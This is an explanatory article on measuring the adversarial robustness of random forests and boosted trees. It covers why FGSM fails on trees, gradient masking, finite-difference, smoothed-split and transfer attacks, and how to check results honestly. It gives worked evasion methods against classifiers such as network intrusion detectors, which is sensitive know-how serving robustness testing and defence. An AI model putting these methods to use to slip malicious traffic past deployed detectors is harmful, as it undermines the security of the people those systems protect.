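# Testing the adversarial robustness of random forests: fast gradient sign attacks, their limits, and stronger tests

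## Tree ensembles, evasion attacks and the fast gradient sign method

Random forests and gradient-boosted trees are both tree ensembles, which are models that combine the outputs of many decision trees. A random forest classifier averages the trees' outputs, while gradient boosting adds trees one at a time during training and sums their outputs. A classifier's adversarial robustness is its ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters the input to cause an error. The best-known method for altering inputs this way is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced for neural networks in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). FGSM uses the gradient of the model's loss (the measure of error that training minimises) to find the direction in which changing each feature raises the loss, then moves every feature by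 the same small amount in its direction. Tree ensembles have no usable gradient, but researchers still report FGSM results for random forests, sometimes as evidence of robustness and sometimes as evidence of fragility.

The robustness of tree ensembles matters in practice because they are widely used for everyday prediction on tabular data, where an input is a row of measurements. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, gradient boosting accounted for 32% of all reported AI use cases. Transformer-based models came second with 10%, followed by random forests and decision trees. A third of the firms used AI to detect fraud, though the survey does not break that use down by model type. For network intrusion detection, Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, describes tree ensembles as the strongest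 and most common choice on flow features, which are summary statistics of a network connection. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) cites a random forest for medical-industry records. But robustness testing developed around neural networks that classify images, and *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) notes that most methods and benchmarks still concentrate there. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reviewed the defences of the time in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* and found that all of them assumed a differentiable model.

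### From an input to a score

A decision tree is a set of nested comparisons. Each internal node compares one feature with a fixed number, the split threshold. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) uses the convention that the input goes left if the feature is at most the threshold and right if it is above. The path ends at a leaf, and the number stored there is the tree's output. Some trees test a combination of features at one node, but they take a lot of computation to build and are rare in ensembles.

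An ensemble of K trees combines the outputs f₁(x), …, f_K(x) into one score:

score(x) = a · (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x))

As Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, write it, a random forest sets a = 1/K and gradient-boosted trees set a = 1. The larger difference lies in how the trees grow. In a random forest each tree gets its own random sample of the training data, and at each node the algorithm considers only a random subset of the features. It tries the possible thresholds and keeps the split that separates the classes best. The trees do not depend on one another. Boosting works in sequence. With all earlier trees fixed, the next tree f is the one that minimises

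Σᵢ l(yᵢ, ŷᵢ + f(xᵢ)) + Ω(f)

where ŷᵢ is the current score of training example i, yᵢ its true label, l the loss and Ω a penalty on complicated trees. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026), an intrusion-detection study, gives this objective for XGBoost, a widely used boosting library.

The gradient in "gradient boosting" is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score ŷᵢ, which the training algorithm uses to correct each example's score. FGSM requires the derivative of the loss with respect to the input features, which neither gradient-boosted trees nor random forests provide.

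The classifier turns a score into a label by comparing it with a cut-off, which for boosted trees is usually zero. In the original random forest design, each tree casts one vote for a class, whereas the Python library scikit-learn averages the trees' probabilities. The documentation quoted on the scikit-learn mailing list, in *random forests and multi-class probability*, defines a tree's probability for a class as the share of that class among the training examples in the leaf. If every leaf holds examples of a single class, averaging is the same as counting votes. The cut-off need not be in the middle of the score range. Zaro sets it so that 1% of benign validation traffic raises an alarm, and a different alarm rate would change which altered inputs get through.

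The shape of the score matters most to an attacker. Each comparison on the way to a leaf restricts one feature to one side of a threshold, so the inputs that reach a given leaf fill a box defined by an interval, possibly unbounded, for each feature. An input lies in one such box per tree. The overlap of these K boxes is also a box, and the score is constant inside it because each tree's output is constant there. The score can change only when the input crosses a split threshold, and it then jumps by the difference between the old and new leaf values, divided by K in a random forest. In a voting forest of 200 trees, one changed vote moves the vote share by half a percentage point, so an attacker facing a unanimous forest has to change about a hundred votes.

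### What an evasion test measures

An evasion attack is a change to an input, made after training, that causes the model to misclassify it. Corrupting the training data is a separate kind of attack, called poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A robustness figure has a definite meaning only once the tester has specified all of these, which together make up the threat model.

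An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, provided that the model classified the original input correctly. With two classes there is only one wrong label, but the direction may still matter. Zaro's attacker, for example, wants malicious traffic to pass as benign and gains nothing from making benign traffic look malicious.

The attacker's capability is usually a perturbation budget, written ε. Under the L∞ norm the budget limits the largest change to any single feature, so the permitted inputs fill a box around the original:

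[x1 − ε, x1 + ε] × [x2 − ε, x2 + ε] × … × [xd − ε, xd + ε]

Under the L∞ norm, changing all d features by ε counts as the same size of perturbation as changing one of them by ε. Chen, Zhang and colleagues first rescale every feature to the range from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.1 is a tenth of each feature's range. The L∞ box also suits trees because each node tests a single feature. The attacker can change a node's outcome only if its threshold lies within ε of the input's value on that feature, regardless of changes to the other features.

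An attacker may know everything about the model or almost nothing. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including every threshold and leaf value. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the results. A black-box attack is score-based if those results include the model's output probabilities, and decision-based if they contain only the predicted label. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the input on a substitute model, without querying the target, and then tries the finished input on the target.

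With the threat model in place, each input has a minimal evasion distance, the size of the smallest change that works. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, state it as an optimisation problem. For a classifier c and the L∞ norm it reads:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖∞ over all x′ with c(x′) ≠ c(x)

Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and would still classify correctly under every permitted change. These are the correctly classified inputs whose minimal evasion distance is greater than ε. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which a particular attack found an evading change within the budget.

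Suppose a forest classifies 950 of 1,000 test inputs correctly and an attack evades it on 190 of the 950. The attack's success rate is 20%, and the forest still classifies 760 of the 1,000 inputs correctly, so its accuracy under this attack is 76%. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 76%, and may be far lower because the attack may have missed evading inputs. Similarly, an evading input at distance 0.08 proves that the minimal evasion distance is at most 0.08, but a failed attack proves nothing about that distance. Zaro takes the lowest detection rate over all attacks run, but warns that this is not a certified bound, since a stronger attack could lower it. For a given input, only an exact search is guaranteed to either find an evading input or prove that there is none.

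A model's robust accuracy also depends on which changes the attacker is allowed to make. Chen, Wang and colleagues give an example with four data points and a single split, which has 75% robust accuracy when every point may move within a square box. They then reshape the box to reflect that an attacker can raise one feature more easily than lower it, and that the other feature is harder to change in either direction. The same split then has a robust accuracy of 50%.

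### One step along the gradient, and many

Goodfellow and colleagues start from a linear model, whose score is the dot product w·x of a weight vector w and the input x. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If no component of η may exceed ε in size, the score rises most when each component has size ε and the sign of its weight, η = ε·sign(w). With n features and weights of average size m, the increase is ε·m·n, so for a fixed ε it grows in proportion to n. Goodfellow and colleagues used this accumulation of many tiny changes to explain why image classifiers are so easy to fool. The changes add up to less in a table with forty columns than in an image with thousands of pixels.

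The loss of a neural network is not linear in the input, but near x it is approximately so:

L(θ, x + η, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + η·∇ₓL(θ, x, y)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the true label and ∇ₓL for the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each feature. The right-hand side is linear in η, with the gradient in the role of the weights, so the same argument gives the best perturbation within the L∞ budget. That is FGSM:

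x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function returns +1 for a positive slope, −1 for a negative slope and 0 for a slope of zero. Every feature with a non-zero slope therefore moves by the full ε, however small the slope. If all slopes are non-zero, the result is a corner of the permitted box. The attack requires one gradient computation.

For logistic regression, a linear model with a smooth output, FGSM finds the most damaging input that changes no feature by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and FGSM at ε = 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1, raised the error to 99%. On all ten digits, a maxout network (a type of neural network built from piecewise-linear units) misclassified 89.4% of the images altered with the same ε. For a neural network, FGSM's accuracy in finding the most damaging input depends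 on how well the linear approximation holds over the distance ε.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient along the way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe it as the multi-step version of FGSM:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

The step size α is normally smaller than ε. The projection Π returns the input to the permitted box, and for the L∞ norm it does this by clipping each feature to between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε. PGD with one step from the original input and α = ε is the same as FGSM. Both methods search the box for the point where the loss is highest, and PGD usually gets closer because it can change direction when the slope changes.

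Testers often start PGD from random points in the box and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues did this 100,000 times for each of five images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Their evidence comes from neural networks on two image data sets and does not carry over to a function made up of flat regions, where no starting point has a slope to follow.

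### A forest small enough to check by hand

The following forest has three trees and two features, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1. It labels network traffic as "benign" or "attack", which here means malicious traffic rather than an evasion attack on the classifier.

- Tree 1 votes "benign" if x1 is above 0.40 and at most 0.50, and "attack" otherwise.
- Tree 2 votes "benign" if x2 is above 0.20 and at most 0.30, and "attack" otherwise.
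- Tree 3 votes "attack" if x1 is above 0, and "benign" otherwise.

The majority decides. For x1 above 0, the thresholds cut the plane into nine boxes with these numbers of votes for "attack":

| | x1 up to 0.40 | x1 above 0.40, up to 0.50 | x1 above 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 above 0.30 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| x2 above 0.20, up to 0.30 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| x2 up to 0.20 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The input (0.60, 0.40) lies in the top right box, and all three trees correctly vote "attack". To evade the forest, an attacker has to flip two of these votes. Flipping tree 3's vote requires lowering x1 to 0, a change of 0.60. Tree 1's vote flips when x1 falls to 0.50 and tree 2's when x2 falls to 0.30, a change of only 0.10 in each case. At (0.50, 0.30), trees 1 and 2 vote "benign" and tree 3 votes "attack", so the forest outputs "benign".

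As long as both features move by less than 0.10, x1 stays above 0.50 and x2 above 0.30, so every tree still votes "attack". The minimal evasion distance of this input is therefore 0.10 in the L∞ norm. The attacker needs both changes, since (0.50, 0.40) and (0.60, 0.30) each leave two votes for "attack". In double precision, 0.40 − 0.10 comes out slightly above 0.30, so tree 2 does not change its vote. Attack code should therefore move features slightly past the threshold.

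Suppose we apply FGSM with the usual cross-entropy loss, L = −log p, where p is the share of votes for "attack". By the chain rule, ∇ₓL = −(1/p)·∇ₓp. At (0.60, 0.40), p is 1 and stays at 1 for small movements in any direction, so ∇ₓp and ∇ₓL are both (0, 0). Since the sign of zero is zero, FGSM returns x′ = (0.60, 0.40) for every ε, even when ε is large enough for the box to contain evading inputs.

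PGD also stays where it starts, whether at the original input or at a random point, so using random starts amounts to guessing. At ε = 0.15, the permitted box is 0.30 wide in each feature and the evading corner is 0.05 wide, so a random start lands in that corner once in 36 tries on average.

A tester who ran FGSM on this forest would record a success rate of zero for an input that a change of 0.10 can flip. This is called gradient masking, where evading inputs lie nearby but the gradient is absent or useless for finding them. *SHIELD-IDS* treats the flatness as an advantage of trees and adds two boosted ensembles to its detector, arguing that attack directions computed from gradients are largely uninformative against them. This is correct, but it doesn't establish how near the evading inputs are. Kantchelian and colleagues measured minimal evasion distances on a handwritten-digit task and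 found tree ensembles the most brittle of the models they compared, which included neural networks. By contrast, Zaro's random forest still detected 99.7% of malicious flows at ε = 0.2 under a search that used the forest's own thresholds, and an exact search confirmed that the ensembles were this hard to evade. Both sets of models have zero gradients almost everywhere, so the gradient cannot be used to determine whether a forest is brittle.

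*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) concludes that FGSM and PGD cannot be applied to random forests or XGBoost. When an FGSM run on a forest does change the input, the gradient came from some other function, which may be a smoothed or estimated version of the forest or a separate model. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), for example, computed the perturbations on a convolutional neural network and then fed the altered inputs to the forest.

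## Computing or approximating a gradient for the forest itself

FGSM run directly on a forest returns every input unchanged, so accuracy under attack exactly equals clean accuracy at every ε. Even a weak attack would normally change the predictions for a few borderline inputs once ε is large, so identical accuracy at every ε suggests that no input moved. Anyone running or reviewing such a test should count how many attacked inputs differ from their originals.

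The slope is undefined rather than zero at a split threshold. In the example forest with x2 fixed at 0.40, the share of votes for "attack" is 2/3 at x1 = 0.50 and 1 immediately to the right. The average slope over a small distance h to the right is therefore (1/3)/h, which grows without limit as h shrinks. Few inputs fall exactly on a threshold, though, because scikit-learn puts each threshold halfway between two neighbouring training values.

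The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a Python library of attacks and defences, uses a wrapper to connect each kind of model to the attacks. In *art.estimators.classification.scikitlearn*, the wrappers for logistic regression and support vector machines have a function for the loss gradient. The random forest wrapper gives access to predictions, loss values and the trees themselves, but has no gradient function. ART's FGSM class accepts only classifiers with loss gradients, so it does not accept the forest wrapper. ART also has an attack that reads a decision tree and pushes features 0.001 past its thresholds, but it works on a single scikit-learn tree, not a forest.

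In an older release of Foolbox, a similar library, the failure is less visible. The FGSM entry in *Gradient-based attacks* carries the note "Does not do anything if the model does not have a gradient." A script that only counts misclassified outputs would then log a success rate of zero, the same result it would log for a perfectly robust model.

A zero gradient shows only that the score is constant up to the nearest split threshold, which may be very close. If a forest has a thousand evenly spaced thresholds on a feature scaled to the range from 0 to 1, an input is never more than about 0.0005 from one of them. Crossing that threshold may change one tree's output, but this changes the forest's label only if the attacker needed just one more vote.

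### Finite differences

One can estimate a slope without a formula for it by querying the model on either side of the input:

slope in feature i ≈ [p(x + h·eᵢ) − p(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here p is the model's score, h is the step, and eᵢ is the vector that changes feature i by 1 and leaves the rest alone. For the example forest at (0.60, 0.40), with p as the share of votes for "attack", three steps in x1 give:

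| Step h | p at x1 − h | p at x1 + h | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 (x1 = 0.599) | 1 (x1 = 0.601) | 0 |
| 0.15 | 2/3 (x1 = 0.45) | 1 (x1 = 0.75) | 1.11 |
| 0.25 | 1 (x1 = 0.35) | 1 (x1 = 0.85) | 0 |

The step of 0.001 crosses no threshold. The step of 0.25 crosses two, so tree 1 changes its vote at 0.50 and changes it back at 0.40. Only steps from 0.10 to just under 0.20 land in the strip where tree 1 votes "benign".

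The same holds for x2, where a step of 0.15 also gives 1.11. Both slopes are positive, so an attacker who wants fewer votes for "attack" lowers both features. FGSM at ε = 0.15 moves the input to (0.45, 0.25), which the forest labels "benign". With h = 0.001 or 0.25, FGSM at the same budget doesn't move the input, so whether this input counts as evaded depends on the tester's choice of h.

Measuring on one side only is worse here. The forward difference, [p(x + h·eᵢ) − p(x)]/h, measures only the effect of increasing each feature. The example forest has no thresholds above 0.60 in x1 or above 0.40 in x2, so it returns zero for every h, although the evading inputs lie only 0.10 away in the other direction.

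Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, built a complete attack on image classifiers from symmetric differences. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which means optimisation using only a function's values. Their untargeted attack looks for a nearby input x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max( log p_true(x′) − log p_other(x′), −κ )

where p_true is the probability of the original class, p_other that of the most probable other class, c a weight, and κ a margin that can be zero. The distance is Euclidean, so ZOO does not search an L∞ box as FGSM does. At each round the attack picks a feature at random, estimates its slope from two queries, and updates it with Adam, a standard optimiser that keeps running averages of past slopes.

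Estimating the gradient for one feature or a small batch at a time reduces the number of queries needed on images. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so one full gradient would take 536,406 queries, two per value. A table with forty columns needs only 80. For most forests, the step size matters much more than the number of queries.

Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001 in all their experiments. That suits a smooth function, for which the error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to h². The convergence results they cite also assume smoothness. They note that the method could in principle attack other classifiers that output class scores, but their experiments are on neural networks. For a forest, a smaller h makes the estimate less useful because fewer thresholds lie within h of the input. In the forest with a thousand evenly spaced thresholds, only one input in five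 has a threshold within 0.0001. If crossing it changes one vote out of 200, the estimated slope is 0.005/0.0002 = 25, which looks steep but reflects a single tree. FGSM uses only the sign of the slope, so it moves the feature by the full ε because of that one vote.

Small steps can have no effect on whole-number features. If a yes/no feature is coded as 0 or 1 and the threshold is halfway between them, at 0.5, a step of 0.0001 from either value never reaches it. This may partly explain why *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* found that extra queries did not make ZOO stronger against XGBoost on phishing data with binary and ternary features. The attack in that study also differed from the original ZOO because it used forward differences and moved features by the sign of the estimate, so two results labelled "ZOO" can come from rather different attacks.

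Default settings vary as well. In Holistic AI's *holisticai.robustness.attackers.ZooAttack*, `variable_h` defaults to 0.2, which is 2,000 times the original step. On the example forest at (0.60, 0.40), a step of 0.2 lowers x1 to 0.40 and x2 to 0.20. Both fall just outside the strips where a tree votes "benign", so the estimate is zero again.

When every tree in a voting forest agrees, p_other is exactly 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity. The loss is then infinite on both sides of the input, so the difference between the two losses is undefined. Attack code for forests therefore has to add a small constant before taking the logarithm.

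Finite differences change one feature at a time, so no choice of h lets them detect a vote that changes only when two features change together. Suppose a tree votes "benign" only if x1 is at most 0.50 and x2 is at most 0.30. From (0.60, 0.40), lowering either feature alone, by any amount, leaves the vote at "attack", so both estimated slopes are zero.

A tester who still wants to use this kind of attack should try several step sizes for each feature and report them. Step sizes much larger than ε are suspect because the gradient estimate then depends on thresholds that the attacker may not be allowed to reach.

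### Smoothing the splits

Finite differences need only the model's scores. Someone who has the trees themselves can build a differentiable copy. Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, replace the yes-or-no answer at each split with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The input goes to the upper side of the split with weight

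s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − threshold)/τ))

and to the lower side with weight 1 − s. The temperature τ sets the width of the transition, and as τ approaches zero the copy turns back into the original tree. In the published version τ is multiplied by the feature's standard deviation, so that one setting works for features on different scales. An input to the copy reaches every leaf to some degree. The weight of a leaf is the product of the weights along its path, and the tree's output is the weighted sum of its leaf values.

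The slope of s is s(1 − s)/τ. The table gives this slope for a split at 0.50 and an input at 0.60, taking the standard deviation as 1. The last column gives the score for "attack" at (0.45, 0.25) from a copy of the example forest with all three trees smoothed in the same way. The real forest has a score of 1/3 at that point and outputs "benign".

| τ | Slope of the split at 0.60 | Copy's score for "attack" at (0.45, 0.25) |
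|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.97 | 0.74 |
| 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 0.002 | about 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.33 |

At τ = 0.002 the copy matches the forest closely, but its gradient is too small to use. Castiglione and colleagues take steps proportional to the gradient, so a gradient of 10⁻¹⁹ leaves the input effectively unchanged. FGSM needs only the gradient's sign, so in theory it could still work. But in double precision s rounds to exactly 1 at this distance, so code that computes s(1 − s) gets exactly 0 and loses the sign.

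At τ = 0.10 the slopes are large enough to use and point in the right direction. Starting from (0.60, 0.40) with ε = 0.15, FGSM on the copy lowers both features and reaches (0.45, 0.25), which evades the real forest. But the copy still labels that point "attack", with a score of 0.74, so a tester who waits for the copy's label to change would record a failure. The opposite error also occurs, when the copy's label changes but the forest's does not. The tester therefore has to check each candidate on the real forest, preferably after every step, because a multi-step attack can enter an evading box and then leave it.

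Castiglione and colleagues tested the attack on random forests and XGBoost models with three public data sets: German Credit, Adult Salary and Breast Cancer. The forests had 100 trees of depth at most 4. The comparison included GenAttack, which improves a population of candidate inputs by a genetic algorithm, and NES, which estimates a gradient from random samples around the input. Uniform random changes served as the baseline. For random forests at the smallest budget, accuracy in per cent, averaged over three folds of the data, came out as follows:

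| Data | Before attack | Smoothed trees | GenAttack | NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 71.9 | 44.8 | 42.9 | 45.6 |
| Adult Salary | 77.6 | 7.1 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| Breast Cancer | 95.4 | 7.4 | 8.1 | 10.6 |

Random changes left accuracy at 43.7% on Adult Salary and 89.9% on Breast Cancer, so the copy's gradients were clearly informative about the real forest. However, the budgets are large. Even the smallest, ε = 0.2, lets a median value move to any point between the 30th and 70th percentiles. Because ε measures a shift in percentile rank here, these figures are not comparable with results at ε = 0.2 on features scaled to the range from 0 to 1.

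On XGBoost with German Credit, the smoothed-tree attack missed many evading inputs. It left accuracy at 42.3%, while GenAttack lowered it to 25.4%. The standard deviations over the folds were large (8.6 and 7.3 points), but the ranking was the same at all three budgets. A tester who ran only the smoothed-tree attack would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

The copy's shape explains part of the shortfall. Even after smoothing, its surface has nearly flat stretches where gradient descent gets stuck, and sometimes the nearest evading input lies beyond a small rise in the surface. Castiglione and colleagues therefore scaled one randomly chosen feature slightly up or down at each step. In a separate set of runs on the same XGBoost task, this noise lowered accuracy from 42.5% to 36.3%, still well above GenAttack's result.

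The choice of temperature τ also mattered. A temperature of 0.1 usually did better than 0.001, at which the sigmoids were nearly saturated. On German Credit, a temperature of 1 did badly because inputs that fooled the copy no longer fooled the original model. Castiglione and colleagues chose τ by grid search. A tester who uses one default value for every data set may get a weak attack without noticing.

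The attack's main advantage was speed. On the random forests, it ran more than ten times as fast as NES and over 100 times as fast as GenAttack. A smoothed tree takes more computation than a real one because the input reaches all the leaves instead of one, and the number of leaves can double with each level of depth. A variant that samples a single path per tree was another two to eight times faster and only slightly less effective. Trees of depth 4 have at most 16 leaves, but scikit-learn by default grows a forest's trees until they separate the training data, so the timings may differ for forests grown that way. Castiglione and colleagues caution that the test is not guaranteed to find every weakness.

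### Gradient masking and the backward-pass approximation

Borrowing a gradient for a model that lacks one became prominent in research on neural networks. In early 2018 many proposed defences appeared to withstand PGD and similar attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine of them from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, none of which had a proof of robustness. Seven relied on gradient masking. Under the threat models the defences' designers had chosen, the paper's new attacks broke six of the seven completely, reducing accuracy to between 0 and 9%, and one partially, reducing it to 55%.

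Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for masking that follows from a defence's design, and distinguish three causes. Gradients may be shattered, meaning that a non-differentiable operation makes them incorrect or nonexistent; they may be random, because the defence randomises the input or the network; or they may vanish or explode in a very deep computation. An ordinary forest has shattered gradients because its splits are hard comparisons, even though no one intended them as a defence. *SHIELD-IDS* is closer to what Athalye and colleagues describe, since it adds boosted trees to a detector because the trees' gradients are uninformative.

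Their remedy for shattered gradients is backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). BPDA leaves the forward pass, which computes the network's output, unchanged. On the backward pass, which computes the gradient, it replaces the non-differentiable layer with a smooth function. Many defences of the time cleaned up the image x before classifying it, and the cleaned image g(x) was close to x. The attacker can therefore treat g as the identity on the backward pass, computing the classifier's gradient at g(x) and applying it to x. The direction is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack needs more steps.

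Athalye and colleagues also tried using the smooth function on both passes. This failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another. Castiglione and colleagues also compute both passes on the smoothed copy, but their attack matched or beat NES on most of the tasks, so the problem does not fully apply to trees.

For FGSM on a forest with two classes, the final score can come from either the forest or the copy without changing the attack. The loss gradient is −(1/p)·∇p, and using a different positive p in the factor 1/p changes the gradient's length but none of its signs. The choice between hard and smooth values does matter inside the trees. If every split keeps its hard answer on the forward pass and takes only its slope from the sigmoid, a split contributes only if the input reaches it and the tree's output would differ on its other side. For example,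 if tree 1 of the example forest tests 0.40 first and then 0.50, an input at x1 = 0.60 reaches both splits. The split at 0.40 contributes nothing, because its lower side also leads to "attack". The split at 0.50 contributes its full slope, 1.97 at τ = 0.10, compared with 1.45 for tree 1 when both splits are smooth on both passes. Both methods tell the attacker to lower x1.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a gradient attack is failing because of masking:

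- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds evading inputs where the gradient attack finds none.
- Increasing the budget does not increase success.

Direct FGSM on the example forest shows all of these signs except the first. The one-step comparison is uninformative here because FGSM and PGD both fail completely. FGSM's success rate stays at zero however large the budget, random points in the box sometimes evade the forest, and the finite-difference attack with h = 0.15 succeeds using only the forest's scores.

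These checks take little effort, and failing any of them discredits a claim of robustness based on direct FGSM, but passing them all proves much less. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) observed that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that inject random noise into a network. They argue that the signs do not cover every case of gradient obfuscation, so a model that shows none of them may still not be robust.

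## Transferring an attack from a substitute model

The most common way to run FGSM against a random forest is a transfer attack, which takes the gradient from a differentiable substitute model trained for the same task. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) attacked a remote neural network using a local one as the substitute. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) extended the attack to other kinds of model, including decision trees. The forest's accuracy under attack depends on the substitute as well as the forest, so it is hard to interpret without a description of both.

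### The procedure

1. Collect inputs for the same task and label them, using either the forest's predictions or the true labels.
2. Train a differentiable model on them.
3. Measure how often the substitute and the forest give the same label to inputs that neither has seen.
4. Run FGSM or PGD on the substitute, starting from test inputs that the forest classifies correctly.
5. Give the altered inputs to the forest and count the wrong labels.

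A substitute trained on the forest's predictions learns to imitate that forest, including its mistakes. Each label takes one query, which matters to an outside attacker but matters little to a tester who has the forest on disk. Training on the true labels takes no queries, but the substitute then learns the original task rather than the forest's behavior. If the forest returns probabilities, the tester can also train the substitute to reproduce them, which preserves information about how many trees disagreed.

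The substitute doesn't need the forest's training data. In one experiment in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2019), the target and the substitute were trained on separate sets of 5,900 images, and the substitute learned from true labels without querying the target. Cutting the substitute's data to a fifth made little difference to the errors its attacks caused in the target. Training both models on the same data gives the attacker more knowledge than an outsider would normally have. That is acceptable in a worst-case test, but the tester should report that the models shared data.

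The substitute's architecture limits which directions the attack can take. The inputs (0.60, 0.40) and (0.30, 0.10) to the example forest are both labelled "attack". With ε = 0.15, the first evades the forest if both features go down and the second if both go up, and both become (0.45, 0.25). A linear substitute has the same slopes everywhere, so FGSM moves both inputs in the same direction and at most one evades the forest. A small neural network can learn different slopes at the two inputs.

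A substitute must agree with the forest on ordinary inputs, but high agreement can be misleading. The example forest outputs "benign" on about 1% of the unit square. If the test inputs are spread evenly over the square, a substitute that always outputs "attack" agrees with the forest on 99% of them but has no gradient. Agreement is therefore worth measuring separately for each class, and also on inputs moved by ε in random directions, which are closer to the inputs the attack will produce. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow report substitutes that matched their targets on over 80% of labels, but the targets they list for this result are neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines and nearest neighbours, not trees.

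In step 4, the tester has to decide how much further to change the input once the substitute mislabels it. The forest's decision boundary differs from the substitute's, so an input that only just fools the substitute may not fool the forest. Demontis and colleagues therefore use the whole perturbation budget to make the substitute as confident as possible in the wrong label. When the substitute is non-linear, they also start the attack from more than one point.

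Errors in the code tend to matter most in step 5. Neural networks usually need scaled features and forests do not, so a project may contain two versions of the data. If the forest was trained on raw values, the tester has to convert the altered inputs back to the raw scale before passing them to the forest. Running the whole attack code with ε = 0 should reproduce the forest's clean accuracy exactly. If it does not, the later results are invalid.

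A tester can also repeat the attack with several substitutes and count it as successful on an input if the forest misclassifies any of the altered versions. This can only lower the measured accuracy, and it shows how much the first result depended on one training run. The Python library SecML has a worked example, *Transferability of Evasion Attacks*, whose targets include a decision tree and a random forest.

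### When an attack transfers

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow compared six models on handwritten digits. They computed altered images on one model at a time, using FGSM with ε = 0.25 where the model allowed it, and tested them on the others. A single decision tree was the most vulnerable target. It misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the images, depending on which model they were computed on, and 87.42% of those computed on logistic regression. The deep neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27%. The study's "ensemble" is a vote among five different kinds of model, not a random forest.

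In a separate experiment, attacks computed on one decision tree transferred less well to other trees. Papernot and colleagues suggest this may be because trees are non-differentiable, but the size of the changes could also explain it. In the six-model comparison, their attack on trees made changes averaging 1.05% in total size, against 11.5% for the attacks on the neural network, logistic regression and the support vector machine. A tiny change fitted to one tree's thresholds is unlikely to cross another tree's thresholds, while a large change to many pixels crosses thresholds in almost any tree.

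Demontis and colleagues give a theory of transfer. Write g for the gradient of the target's loss and ĝ for the gradient of the substitute's loss at the same input. If the target's loss is roughly linear over the distance ε, an attack with a Euclidean budget raises it by

ε · ‖g‖ · cos(angle between g and ĝ)

For FGSM the corresponding increase is ε · sign(ĝ)·g. Two factors follow from the formula. The first is the size of the target's gradient, since a target with steep slopes is easier to attack from any substitute. The second is the alignment of the two gradients, measured by their cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way. A third factor is how much the substitute's loss at a given input changes when the substitute is retrained on a fresh sample. If it changes a lot, the attack probably exploits peculiarities of one training set.

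The experiments on neural networks, support vector machines and linear models support this. For telling 8s from 9s, the correlation between alignment and the relative success of the transferred attack was 0.91. Attacks from simpler substitutes also transferred better. With a Euclidean budget of 2, attack images computed on a weakly regularised linear support vector machine gave an average error of 22% across the targets. Strong regularisation, which penalises large weights and so makes the loss smoother, raised the average error to 69%.

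The formula does not fit forests. Their gradient g is zero almost everywhere, so under the formula no transferred attack should raise their loss. But in the same experiment, two kinds of 30-tree forest with a clean error of 2% had errors of 42% to 54% at a budget of 1, whichever of the ten substitutes was used to make the images. The other targets had errors between 2% and 28%. The forests' higher errors must come from steps in the score that the linear approximation leaves out.

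Demontis and colleagues found a tree that tested whether a pixel was above 0.002, which is about halfway between black (0) and the darkest grey (1/255). The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. A Euclidean budget of 1 spread evenly over 784 pixels moves each by 1/28, or about 0.036, which is more than enough to cross such a threshold. Because the attack changes almost every pixel, it very probably changes at least one feature on every path through a tree.

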